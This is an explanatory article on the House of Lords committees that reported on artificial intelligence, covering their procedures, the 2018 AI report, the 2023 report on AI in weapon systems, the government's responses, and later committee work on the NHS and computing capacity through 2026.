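# The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee and the other Lords committees that reported on artificial intelligence

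## Which House of Lords committees have reported on AI, and what kind of body is each?

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, does much of its investigative work through select committees. These are cross-party groups of its members (peers) that take evidence on a subject and report with recommendations. Three of these committees published major reports on artificial intelligence (AI) between 2018 and 2024. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, covered the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023) covered AI in weapons. *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) covered the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to process and produce language.

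A temporary Lords committee on AI wrote the 2018 report and then ceased to exist. A second temporary committee, on AI in weapon systems, wrote the 2023 report. The Communications and Digital Committee, which is permanent and still sits, wrote the 2024 report. People often wrongly credit all three reports to "the Lords AI committee" or to the House's Science and Technology Committee, which wrote none of them.

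The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into personalised medicine and AI in the National Health Service on 3 March 2026. Lord Mair, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), has chaired the committee since January 2025.

| Body | Official type | Remit | Existence | Chair when it reported | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Ad hoc (temporary) | "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence" | 29 June 2017 to April 2018 | Lord Clement-Jones | *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, HL Paper 100, 16 April 2018 |
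| AI in Weapon Systems Committee | Special inquiry (temporary) | "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems" | January to December 2023 | Lord Lisvane | *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, HL Paper 16, 1 December 2023 |
| Communications and Digital Committee | Sessional (permanent) | to "consider the media, digital and creative industries" | Since April 2007 | Baroness Stowell of Beeston | *Large language models and generative AI*, HL Paper 54, 2 February 2024 |
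| Science and Technology Committee | Sessional (permanent) | "to consider science and technology" | Since 1979 | Not applicable (Lord Mair chairs it now) | None of the three |

The House gives each committee a remit, which defines what it may examine. The remits of the two temporary committees mentioned AI explicitly. Those of the two permanent committees don't, so each covers AI under a broader word, "digital" in one case and "technology" in the other. UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page still describes that committee's remit in the present tense, years after the committee finished.

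### What a select committee can and cannot do

The House creates a select committee by passing "orders of appointment", which, under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, set its remit, powers and membership. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, who oversees committee business as Senior Deputy Speaker, explained in a written answer, UK Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), that the Committee of Selection proposes members from nominations made through the "Usual Channels" (the parties' business managers). The House then agrees the names without holding an election. Peers outside the main parties and groups may apply to the Senior Deputy Speaker directly. A committee typically has about 12 members, though the 2018 AI committee had 13, including a bishop.

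Once appointed, a committee calls for written evidence, questions witnesses in public and sometimes makes visits. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited the AI company DeepMind in September 2017, and later Cambridge and the BBC. Members then agree a report, and the government replies in writing. The House expects the reply within two months, but the government does not always meet that deadline. It took nine weeks to answer the Science and Technology Committee's February 2026 report on forensic science, and about thirteen to answer its November 2025 report on financing science and technology companies.

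A debate in the chamber usually follows, on a motion that the House "takes note" of the report. Hansard, the official record of debates, shows Lord Norton of Louth moving one in April 2025 on the work of a temporary committee on public inquiries (*Public Inquiries*, 2025). Such a motion lets the House discuss a report without voting on its recommendations, and passing the motion commits nobody to carrying them out.

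A committee therefore cannot make law or force ministers to act. For example, the government rejected the 2018 committee's recommendation that it change its definition of autonomous weapons, and the committee could not press the point because it had dissolved. A committee's influence depends on the quality of its evidence, the standing of its members and ministers' obligation to give reasons in public.

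### Subjects in the Lords, departments in the Commons

Most select committees in the House of Commons, the elected chamber, follow a government department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published a report on AI safety in November 2026, examines the spending, administration and policy of the department with the same name, according to its *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Committees of this kind have to change when ministers reorganise government departments. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that Burnham's new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026.

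Lords committees each cover a theme instead, so the remit "to consider science and technology" did not change then. The Lords Liaison Committee argued in *Review of investigative and scrutiny committees* (2020) that themes leave fewer policy areas uncovered and avoid duplicating the work of the Commons. The Liaison Committee allocates resources among the Lords committees and recommends which temporary ones to appoint. The drawback of themes is that they overlap. AI in a hospital, for example, involves science, digital technology and public services, so more than one committee can claim it.

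The Liaison Committee acknowledged that the House's committees had grown piecemeal over five decades with no guiding logic, and Connolly (2022), in *A history of select committee scrutiny in the house of lords*, reached much the same view. Joint committees draw members from both Houses, so their reports do not belong to the Lords alone. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026.

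### Permanent and temporary committees

The procedural handbook calls the permanent committees "sessional" because they continue from one session to the next. UK Parliament calls them "permanent" in its explainer for the public, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, also uses "investigative". All three terms refer to committees that cover a broad subject and that the House reappoints every session. The House last reappointed them on 14 May 2026, when Lord Ponsonby moved the motions for the new session, as Hansard's *Built Environment Committee* (2026) records.

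A permanent committee and its remit continue, but its members change because a rotation rule moves them off after a fixed period. In 2019 Lord McFall of Alcluith, then Senior Deputy Speaker, conceded that the rule could remove many members of one committee at once, with a loss of expertise. Even so, a permanent committee can choose its next inquiry without asking the House for a new remit. It can also return to an earlier inquiry once ministers have had time to act, as the Science and Technology Committee did in its forensic science report.

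A temporary committee has one task and ceases to exist on completing it. This gives it focus, but no committee remains to examine the government's reply. Until 2019, this lack of follow-up was one of the two main complaints about the system. The House then agreed a remedy, which Lord McFall set out in Hansard's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2019). The former chair may ask the Liaison Committee to follow up the report. If it agrees, it co-opts the chair and three former members, holds a few evidence sessions and publishes a short report, to which the government must respond. The Liaison Committee followed up the 2018 AI committee's report in this way in 2020.

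### How the House chooses its temporary committees

Since 2012 the House has usually appointed only four temporary committees a session, and it normally reserves at least one for post-legislative scrutiny (checking how well an existing Act of Parliament has worked). That leaves at most three for all other subjects. But in the round that produced the weapons committee, the Liaison Committee gave all four places to general topics because it thought the proposals were so strong, as its chair told the House in December 2022 (Hansard, 2022).

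The process takes about four months, and the round for 2026 shows the steps.

1. **Proposals.** The Liaison Committee invites peers to suggest topics. This time it received 41, and it published them all.
2. **Shortlist.** Members cut the list to seven and received a scoping note on each.
3. **Presentations.** On 12 November 2025 the seven proposers came in at ten-minute intervals to make their case and answer questions, as the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions document* (2025) records. One of them wanted a committee on AI and society, which did not make the final four.
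4. **Recommendation.** The Liaison Committee settled on four topics at the same meeting and published its report on 26 November.
5. **Approval.** The House agreed the report on 8 December, after one short speech.
6. **Appointment.** On 27 January 2026 the House passed motions setting up the committees and naming their members.
7. **Inquiry and report.** Each committee had until November 2026 to finish, after which it dissolved.

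The presentations came out of the 2019 review, in answer to the other main complaint, that backbench peers had too little say in which committees were set up. The Liaison Committee had shortlisted and selected proposals without presentations when the House agreed to a committee on AI in April 2017. In 2022 Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 inquiry, appeared in person to argue for a committee on AI in weapons. Proposing a committee does not carry the right to chair it, and Lord Lisvane became the chair.

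The Liaison Committee judges proposals against four published criteria. Lord Gardiner of Kimble, Lord Ponsonby's predecessor, read them to the House in December 2025, as Hansard (2025) records. A temporary committee should:

- make the best use of peers' knowledge and experience;
- complement the work of existing select committees, including the departmental ones in the Commons;
- deal with policy that crosses departmental boundaries;
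- be able to finish within ten months.

Two of these criteria have become stricter since the weapons committee was chosen. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022), the second criterion mentioned only the Commons departmental committees, and the fourth allowed a year. The second now also covers the Lords' own permanent committees. The practical change may be small, because in 2022 the Liaison Committee already weighed the work of other committees as a "wider factor", along with the balance of topics and the chance of early legislation. An AI proposal meets the third criterion almost automatically, but the second becomes harder to meet as other committees do more on AI.

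The time limit affects what a temporary committee can attempt. In 2022 the Liaison Committee warned that some of its chosen subjects were broad, and told the new committees to plan for what they could do in ten months. It also asked them to meet on Mondays or Thursdays, because committee rooms were scarce midweek. The 2018 committee, whose remit covered the economic, ethical and social impact of AI, published its report about nine and a half months after it was appointed.

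### How "ad hoc" became "special inquiry", and Communications became "Communications and Digital"

The two temporary AI committees were the same kind of body under different official names. The name changed from "ad hoc" to "special inquiry" committee between the end of March 2018 and early January 2019. Hansard (2018) records the Liaison Committee asking the House to approve "New ad hoc Committees" in March 2018, and on 10 January 2019 the committee published *Special Inquiry Committee Proposals for 2019–20* (2019). In March 2019, a parliamentary notice carried by Wired-Gov (2019) as *Four special inquiry committees recommended by the Lords Liaison Committee* referred to "special inquiry (formerly ad hoc) committees". Ten days later, Lord McFall spoke of "what we are now calling special inquiry committees" (Hansard, 2019).

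The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of House of Lords Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2019) cannot have introduced the new name, because it came out later, on 17 July 2019. In December 2020 the Liaison Committee's description of its duties still referred to "requests for ad hoc committees", and many people use the old term today.

The review does explain the other change of name, as it recommended new titles and remits for a few permanent committees to close gaps in what the Lords scrutinised. The Liaison Committee received more than fifty suggestions for new committee activity, including one on "Big data and Digital Environment" and another on regulating companies such as Google and Facebook. When the House debated the review on 3 October 2019, the Conservative peer Lord Howell of Guildford complained that technology "cannot just be wrapped up in a little box called 'science'".

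The House agreed the review that day, and the new titles and remits took effect on 22 and 29 October. UK Parliament's *Communications and Digital Committee* entry also gives 29 October as the date the committee's members were appointed, although the committee itself dates from 23 April 2007. In 2020, the Liaison Committee listed "digital" among the subjects on which these changes had increased the House's capacity for scrutiny. The dates and the stated purpose make it almost certain that the Communications Committee became Communications and Digital in October 2019, as part of the effort to close those gaps. The remit given in *Communications and Digital Committee*, an online reference article, now has "digital" between the media and the creative industries, so the committee could take up large language models without the House appointing a new body.

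## What did the two temporary AI committees find, and how did the government respond?

In 2018 ministers agreed with the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the UK did not yet need a general AI law, and put off many of its other proposals. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence agreed with the AI in Weapon Systems Committee that people must stay in control of weapons, but it would not support a new treaty or commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.

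### The 2018 report: existing regulators and a voluntary code

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. It concluded that the UK could be among the world leaders in developing AI, thanks to its companies, universities, start-ups and legal and financial expertise. Members thought many hopes and fears about AI were unrealistic. They discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane", though still pressing.

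The committee's concern about deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) has dated. It worried that enthusiasm for the technique was drawing money away from whatever would produce the next big advance, but the large language models that arrived a few years later are a product of deep learning.

The committee wrote, "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." It thought existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. New data protection law also seemed to address many of its witnesses' concerns about personal data. The committee asked the government to look for gaps in existing rules and check that regulators had enough money for the extra work.

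For the meantime it proposed a voluntary code of conduct for public and private organisations, based on five principles:

- Developers should build AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
- AI should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use AI to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
- All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
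- Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body the government was then setting up, to write the code "with a degree of urgency". The code could later become the basis for a law.

In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), ministers accepted the committee's case against a new law to regulate AI and promised a £10 million fund to help regulators deal with new technologies. They did not commit to the code that the committee had proposed instead, and said only that the Centre would choose its projects after a public consultation. In a 2023 white paper, a later government asked existing regulators to apply five principles of its own, again without a new law.

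Parliament has still not passed a general AI law. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who sat on the 2018 committee, now wants one, and told the House in April 2024 that "it is time to legislate" (Hansard, 2024). His position is consistent with the 2018 report, which ruled out a general law only "at this stage".

### What became of the other 2018 proposals

The government objected most openly to the committee's position on explanations. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. It accepted that this requirement might delay some uses of deep neural networks.

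The health department replied that many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would depend on deep learning, and that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients part of their care. It preferred partial explanations, such as showing how much weight an algorithm gives to each input. The committee's test, if applied strictly today, would rule out many consequential uses of large language models, because developers cannot fully explain the models' answers.

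The table sets other proposals beside the UK government's replies.

| Subject | What the committee proposed | Reply in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Give people a say in "data trusts", which share their data under agreed rules | Would consider how to represent them |
| Health data | Publish a framework for sharing National Health Service data by the end of 2018, and digitise records by 2022 | Described work under way, without accepting either date |
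| Biased data | Fund a competition for tools that audit training data | Agreed that bias was a risk, but did not promise a competition |
| Market power | Review how big technology companies use, and may monopolise, data | The competition regulator had made digital markets a priority and was hiring data scientists |
| Start-ups | Reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund for small AI firms | Refused, because the fund was open to all sectors |
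| Skills | Share the cost of more PhD places with industry, and make more visas available to AI developers | Cited 450 new PhD places and a rise in "exceptional talent" visas that the committee had already called insufficient |
| Schools | Restore social and ethical questions to the computing curriculum | Refused further curriculum changes during that Parliament |
| Legal liability | Ask the Law Commission, which reviews the law, whether existing law covers harm caused by AI | New AI bodies would involve the Commission "as appropriate" |
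| World summit | Hold one in London by the end of 2019 to agree an ethical framework | Described the UK's AI institutions, but did not mention a summit |

Ministers postponed many of their answers by referring the issues to three new bodies: the Centre, the Office for AI and an AI Council drawn from industry, universities and the public sector. Ministers gave partial answers or none to nine recommendations about the Centre because they had not yet consulted on what it should do. The government disbanded the AI Council in 2023, and in early 2024 it absorbed the Office for AI into a department and renamed the Centre.

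Measures similar to a few of the proposals appeared years later. The government held a world summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, almost four years after the committee's deadline. In 2024 Parliament gave the competition regulator new powers over the largest digital companies. In 2025 the Law Commission published a discussion paper that covered gaps in liability for harm caused by AI. The committee had dissolved long before, so its report may have had little influence on these measures.

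### The 2023 report: human control and testing

Lord Lisvane's committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence. Witnesses told it that autonomous weapons could be faster and more accurate than existing ones and could reduce casualties. The committee accepted that such gains were possible but found the net effect hard to determine. Ministers answered all 36 of its conclusions and recommendations in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

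The committee's main demand was for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and particularly over choosing and attacking targets. It argued that people must make the moral decisions in war and that it must be possible to hold someone legally accountable for them. It admitted that no simple minimum level of control would suit every weapon, because the right level depends on the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and where and for how long the system operates.

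The ministry agreed, and accepted that commanders can never pass accountability to a machine, but it uses its own term, "context-appropriate human involvement". This covers every point at which a qualified person directs or limits the system, including testing, training, setting limits beforehand and investigating afterwards. The ministry said a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a weapon used in a complex urban area.

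Under this approach, a weapon could open fire without a human decision at that moment and still count as under human control. The Royal Navy already has a weapon close to this. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a committee member and former defence minister, described Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun that can identify incoming targets and fire at them automatically.

Earl Attlee, who was not on the committee, gave the House an example of why human judgement matters. A drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked in the open, with its crews sitting around campfires. An officer who has read the intelligence reports would see that the unit had given up fighting and would spare it, but the drone's AI might not.

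Attlee then explained why armies may abandon human control anyway. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. He argued that a country fighting for survival would have to use a drone that could find and attack targets without a link. Lord Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had "in a sense argued against himself". But the two examples are compatible, because removing the human may be both dangerous and hard to resist.

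The committee also doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon against every situation it might encounter. It asked for standards covering data quality, resilience and how people and machines work together. The ministry replied that its existing testing was "robust and effective" and that it would update its standards as it learned more. Lord Lisvane complained that the ministry gave no detail.

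Article 36 of an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but a weapon that keeps learning can change after it enters service. The committee wanted the ministry to say how much a weapon could change before it needed another check. The UK government agreed that "material changes" would require another review, but did not set a threshold. It also promised a rulebook on dependable AI for early 2024, but the ministry did not publish it until that November.

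### Parliament, the public and the ministry's money

The committee told the government to win and keep "public confidence and democratic endorsement" for autonomous weapons, according to the House of Lords' *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. It wanted ministers to give Parliament enough time and information to examine their policy, and it warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability."

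The ministry said that it valued scrutiny and would share suitable information, including about classified programmes. Lord Lisvane objected that the ministry made no effort to show how this would work. The ministry also said that defence does not usually consult the public and relies instead on experts, campaigners and academics.

The committee got more of what it wanted on the ministry's AI ethics panel, which advises on policy but had published little. By the April 2024 debate, the ministry had released the panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes of all six meetings. It was still considering whether to publish regular reports on the panel's work.

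The committee also asked for annual figures on defence spending on AI. The ministry replied that AI is usually one part of a larger system, and compared the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who was not on the committee, agreed in a debate that such figures would be impossible to separate out. But in the same debate the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said the ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the previous financial year, and he put its other AI activities at about £400 million. This suggests that the ministry could publish at least a rough estimate.

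Buying AI and recruiting specialists raised fewer disputes of principle. The committee found that the ministry offered AI specialists about half what private companies paid, and asked for new pay scales or staff on loan from industry. It also wanted an independent committee to overhaul how the ministry buys AI. The ministry promised to look at allowances and staff exchanges, and said it would consider an independent body.

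### Critics on both sides

Drone Wars UK welcomed the committee's scepticism about the benefits of autonomous weapons and its call for human control. But it complained that the members came entirely from the political and military establishment, and that some seemed to struggle with the technology. It argued that such a group was never likely to oppose new weapons, and that much of the report was a guide to introducing them. Lord Hamilton, by contrast, had feared that his colleagues would want to regulate the technology out of existence, and was relieved when they didn't.

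Other peers in the debate found the report's title, *Proceed with Caution*, too timid. Viscount Waverley said that caution was "for an ideal world", when war was on the horizon. Lord Stevens wanted to tell the Royal Navy to "continue to proceed with speed", since AI could make up for a shortage of ships. Lord Houghton of Richmond, who had served on the committee, also asked the minister not to let "undue caution" hold back progress. He declared advisory roles with three companies interested in AI for defence.

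Lord Mitchell, another member, called the ministers' reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", and said they had ignored his request for a way to keep the report up to date. He pointed out that the report mentioned the chipmaker Nvidia only once, in a footnote, though by the time of the debate Nvidia was the third most valuable company on the US stock market. Lord Lisvane was milder, giving the reply "two cheers" and listing six points he welcomed, including the commitments on human control and operator training.

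### Nuclear command and a treaty on autonomous weapons

The committee asked the government to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. Lord Lisvane acknowledged that AI could help early warning systems detect attacks. But it would also shorten the time for decisions. Hackers might corrupt it, or officers might mistake its statistical guesses for facts. The Earl of Erroll thought AI might have recognised a past false alarm sooner than people did, but conceded that it might have done the opposite.

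The UK government promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control "regardless of any use of AI", and urged other nuclear states to do the same. This is a weaker safeguard than the committee wanted, because a prime minister could make the final decision and still rely on an incorrect warning from an AI system. No international ban has followed.

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on autonomous weapons and wanted it to prohibit weapons that could not comply with the law of war. Drone Wars UK took this as unequivocal support for a treaty, but Lord Lisvane said in the debate that the outcome could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures.

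The ministry refused to support a new binding instrument. It argued that the law of war already prohibits the conduct that worried the committee. It also declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because it feared that others would use one as the starting point for a ban. It said hostile states would use new rules to restrict responsible countries while ignoring the rules themselves. The Earl of Minto told the House that a quick agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries".

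The UK took part in international talks but preferred to hold them in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the UK co-sponsored draft articles there on weapons that could never be used lawfully. The committee found it "surprising" that the government wanted to confine discussion to this group, which had produced no substantive results in the previous year.

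### The UN talks in 2025 and 2026

After Labour took office in July 2024, Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, urged the new government to change the UK's position and support a treaty (*New UK government AWS treaty*, 2024). Almost 120 countries already supported one, and the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to negotiate it by 2026. But in September 2025 the UK did not join the 42 states, including France and Germany, that said draft rules were ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

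Support elsewhere was broad. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution with a view to negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In September 2026, 128 countries agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The next month, a Peruvian diplomat proposed that states finish a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

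States considered that plan at the Convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and a clear majority supported it at first. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), negotiators then weakened the text step by step to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still rejected the word "negotiate" in the early hours of the final night. The conference settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also described an agreement to keep talking with no firm commitment.

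The UK's preferred forum has not produced the instrument the committee wanted, which supports the committee's doubts about relying on it. It also supports the prediction of Lord Hamilton, who signed the report but told the House he was "absolutely certain" that nothing would happen on this issue. The ministry's warning that hostile states would use new legal rules to constrain the UK has held up less well, because Russia worked in Geneva to prevent such rules. The ministry also feared that a hostile state would sign a treaty and then break it, but this has not been tested.

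## What have the two permanent committees done on AI?

The Science and Technology Committee has mostly examined how researchers, hospitals and companies use AI, and where they need more of it. The Communications and Digital Committee has paid more attention to who controls the technology, whose work its developers copy and how dangerous it could become.

### The Science and Technology Committee: from driverless cars to data centres

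AI appears in the committee's work under several other headings.

| Work | Where AI comes in | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected and autonomous vehicles | Self-driving cars, ships and farm machines | Reported in March 2017 |
| Session with the science secretary, November 2024 | AI in government, regulation of the most advanced models | Evidence only |
| Financing and scaling science and technology companies | Dependence on American technology | Reported in November 2025 |
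| Session with science ministers, March 2026 | Jobs, research funding, regulation | Evidence only |
| Personalised medicine and AI in the National Health Service (NHS) | Diagnosis, drug discovery, health data | Reported on 26 November 2026 |
| UK computing infrastructure | Data centres and processors for AI | Accepting evidence until 15 January 2027 |

The Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry into driverless vehicles in September 2016, nine months before the House appointed its temporary committee on AI. Its report, *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), was mainly about economic benefit. According to the committee's *Government needs to take action to ensure UK benefits from autonomous vehicles*, the government was too preoccupied with cars when marine and agricultural uses might bring benefits sooner. The committee wanted a leadership council for robotics, and large test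 sites in towns and in the countryside. It thought carmakers could pay to develop the vehicles while the government funded the basic science.

The committee was sceptical about the benefits that enthusiasts promised, and asked for a proper cost-benefit analysis. It also worried about cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, and then return control to a driver who may not be ready. In a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2017), the committee's chair, the Earl of Selborne, suggested that it might be wiser to skip this stage of automation. In the same debate Baroness Young of Old Scone, a committee member, recalled that the test car the committee tried in Greenwich got stuck. She doubted that the government would meet its target of having fully self-driving cars on UK roads by 2021, which it missed.

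### Research money and companies that leave

The committee's 2025 report on financing and scaling up companies covered science and technology in general. AI was more prominent when the committee questioned ministers about the report on 3 March 2026 (Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Lord Drayson, a member who chairs an AI company, said the report had highlighted a fear that the UK was becoming a "vassal state" of the United States. British firms and public services depend on American technology, and promising British companies often come under foreign ownership just as they become important.

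Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, replied that the government was pressing pension funds to invest more in the UK and had promised £100 million to buy chips from companies whose designs proved good enough. A new "sovereign AI unit" would back British AI companies. She wanted to work more closely with Europe and other "middle powers", but did not promise an alternative to American systems.

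The committee had also recommended a new council of ministers to coordinate help for growing companies. The government replied that an existing cabinet committee would be enough. Lord Berkeley asked whether that committee had met, how often, and what it had produced, and said he felt the idea had been "shoved into the long grass". Kendall talked about leadership and investment but did not answer his questions.

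Earlier in the session, members had questioned the ministers about research funding. The government had divided £38.6 billion of it into four categories: £14.5 billion for curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion for government and social priorities, £7.4 billion for companies, and the rest for infrastructure and skills. Lord Drayson asked how anyone would see the balance between AI and other subjects, since AI spans all of them. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said the new arrangement suited AI better than the old one, which split money among nine research councils, mostly by discipline. He conceded that the funding agency had explained the changes terribly.

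On jobs, Kendall said she wanted to train 10 million people in AI skills by 2030 and that 1 million had already taken part. She had also set up a unit to study AI's effect on work. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked how many people worked there and whether it would do anything besides research. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, gave no number but said the team was growing and would work openly with academics, employers and unions.

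### What ministers told the committee about regulation

The ministerial sessions are the main exception to the committee's practical approach, because members used them to ask about the dangers of AI. On 5 November 2024, Lord Strasburger cited the warning by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that humans could lose control of AI. He asked whether the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would have the "teeth" to step in if it found something unsafe.

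Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, said such dangers had to be taken very seriously. According to the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), he promised a law that would turn the leading developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties, requiring them to submit models for testing before release. The law would also make the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. Kyle did not say that the institute would be able to block a release.

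Sixteen months later Baroness Jones, who had been a technology minister under Kyle, asked what had happened to the plan. Mian answered that the institute (by then renamed the AI Security Institute) relied on developers' cooperation, and that developers had strengthened their models' safeguards in response to its findings. Kendall described narrower measures, such as planned legislation to cover illegal content from chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act. When Baroness Jones asked whether this meant acting "case by case", without an overall statutory responsibility, Kendall said yes.

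Lord Duncan of Springbank asked what would happen if American companies refused to comply and the US government supported them. Kendall pointed to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The regulator, Ofcom, could have fined the company up to 10% of its relevant worldwide revenue or had the service blocked in the UK, and Grok had changed. Lord Duncan objected that the UK had no equivalent to turn to if such companies left. Kendall said only that she did not believe in a "blanket approach".

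The committee got a clear answer about a change of policy in these exchanges, but they were brief. In March 2026, regulation came up in three of the 23 numbered questions, near the end, when Lord Stern of Brentford was already saying that time was short. In 2024, Lord Strasburger's exchange with Kyle took up one of the 28 numbered questions. The committee has not followed either session with an inquiry into the safety of AI models.

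Members spent longer in 2024 on the government's own use of AI. Kyle had begun testing a chatbot for the government website with 15,000 businesses that day, and told them it would make mistakes. The chair, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, warned about bias as well as privacy. She said an algorithm trained on the records of a company that had never hired a woman might reject female applicants. Baroness Young asked how people would know when an algorithm had been used in a decision about them. Departments were already supposed to publish this information under a government standard, but Kyle believed that fewer than three had done so in the previous year. He promised to enforce the standard. He was open to discussing an internal watchdog, though he thought it would have an enormous amount to monitor.

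### AI in the NHS

The committee launched its NHS inquiry in the same month as the second ministerial session. The inquiry used AI and genomics to explore the wider question of why the health service so often fails to adopt British inventions, as the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* page puts it. HTN's *Personalised medicine and AI inquiry and call for evidence* (2026) quoted the committee's plan to look for "blockages in the system", including procurement, regulators and the NHS's fragmented structure. In June and July, members questioned doctors, hospital technology experts, the head of the medicines regulator and a health minister.

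The resulting report came out on 26 November 2026. It concluded that the NHS produces innovations well but spreads them poorly. Hospitals keep running pilots, but no one is clearly responsible for extending those that work, and too little money is set aside to do it. Lord Mair, the chair, gave the example of sequencing a tumour's DNA to choose a better treatment, which the NHS can do, but often too slowly to help the patient.

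The committee's main remedies, as the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure* (2026) lists them, were:

- commission the most important innovations nationally and deliver them regionally, as the NHS already does with its genomic medicine service;
- protect budgets for putting innovations into use, and make a senior person in each NHS trust responsible for them;
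- build UK-controlled health data and AI systems;
- give the medicines regulator more power over AI that counts as a medical device;
- clarify who regulates general-purpose language models when people use them for healthcare.

The last of these is the most pressing, because a chatbot sold for general use can give medical advice without going through the checks for a medical device. This committee's headline recommendations put much more weight on getting proven systems into use than those of the 2018 AI committee, which had insisted on full explanations. The government's reply is due in late January 2027.

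### Computing power

The committee announced its latest AI inquiry on 23 November 2026 and scheduled the first public hearing for the next day. The inquiry starts from the government's 2025 plan to have at least six gigawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, more than three times the capacity in 2025. According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), members want to know whether the UK lacks computers or whether researchers and small companies can't get access to the ones it has. They will also examine electricity prices, delays in connecting to the grid, water use, and whether private investors will build what they have announced.

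Public computing is a smaller part of the plan. Salmon (2026) reported in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the government had promised to make its network of research supercomputers twenty times larger by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. The government also promised a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. The committee has reason to check the funding, because Kyle told it in 2024 that the previous government had announced an Edinburgh machine without allocating any money, and that he had therefore not cancelled anything.

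The inquiry will also cover what "sovereign AI" should mean, a phrase ministers use without an agreed definition. It could mean owning the data centres, designing the chips, training the models or just having a reliable contract with an American supplier. These options differ greatly in cost, so the committee can't judge whether the government's plans are adequate until it chooses one.

This committee has therefore treated AI mainly as an input to science, health and industry. That suits its expertise and has led it to ask specific questions about money and responsibility that a general inquiry into AI might have missed.

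### The Communications and Digital Committee on large language models

The Communications and Digital Committee approached AI more directly. It began its inquiry into large language models in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and looked mainly at the next three years. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a former Conservative leader of the House, chaired the committee when it reported in February 2024.

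The committee was optimistic about the technology and thought the government was becoming too pessimistic. Ministers had just held the Bletchley Park summit and set up the AI Safety Institute. The committee thought they had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and needed to return to the economic ambitions of their earlier AI strategy. It argued that the UK could not lead on safety for long without successful companies and universities, because they train and employ the experts.

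The committee's complaint was about balance. It still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Kyle promised something close to this nine months later, but Kendall did not pursue it. The committee opposed a broad new law on language models because the technology was too new and a mistake could stifle innovation.

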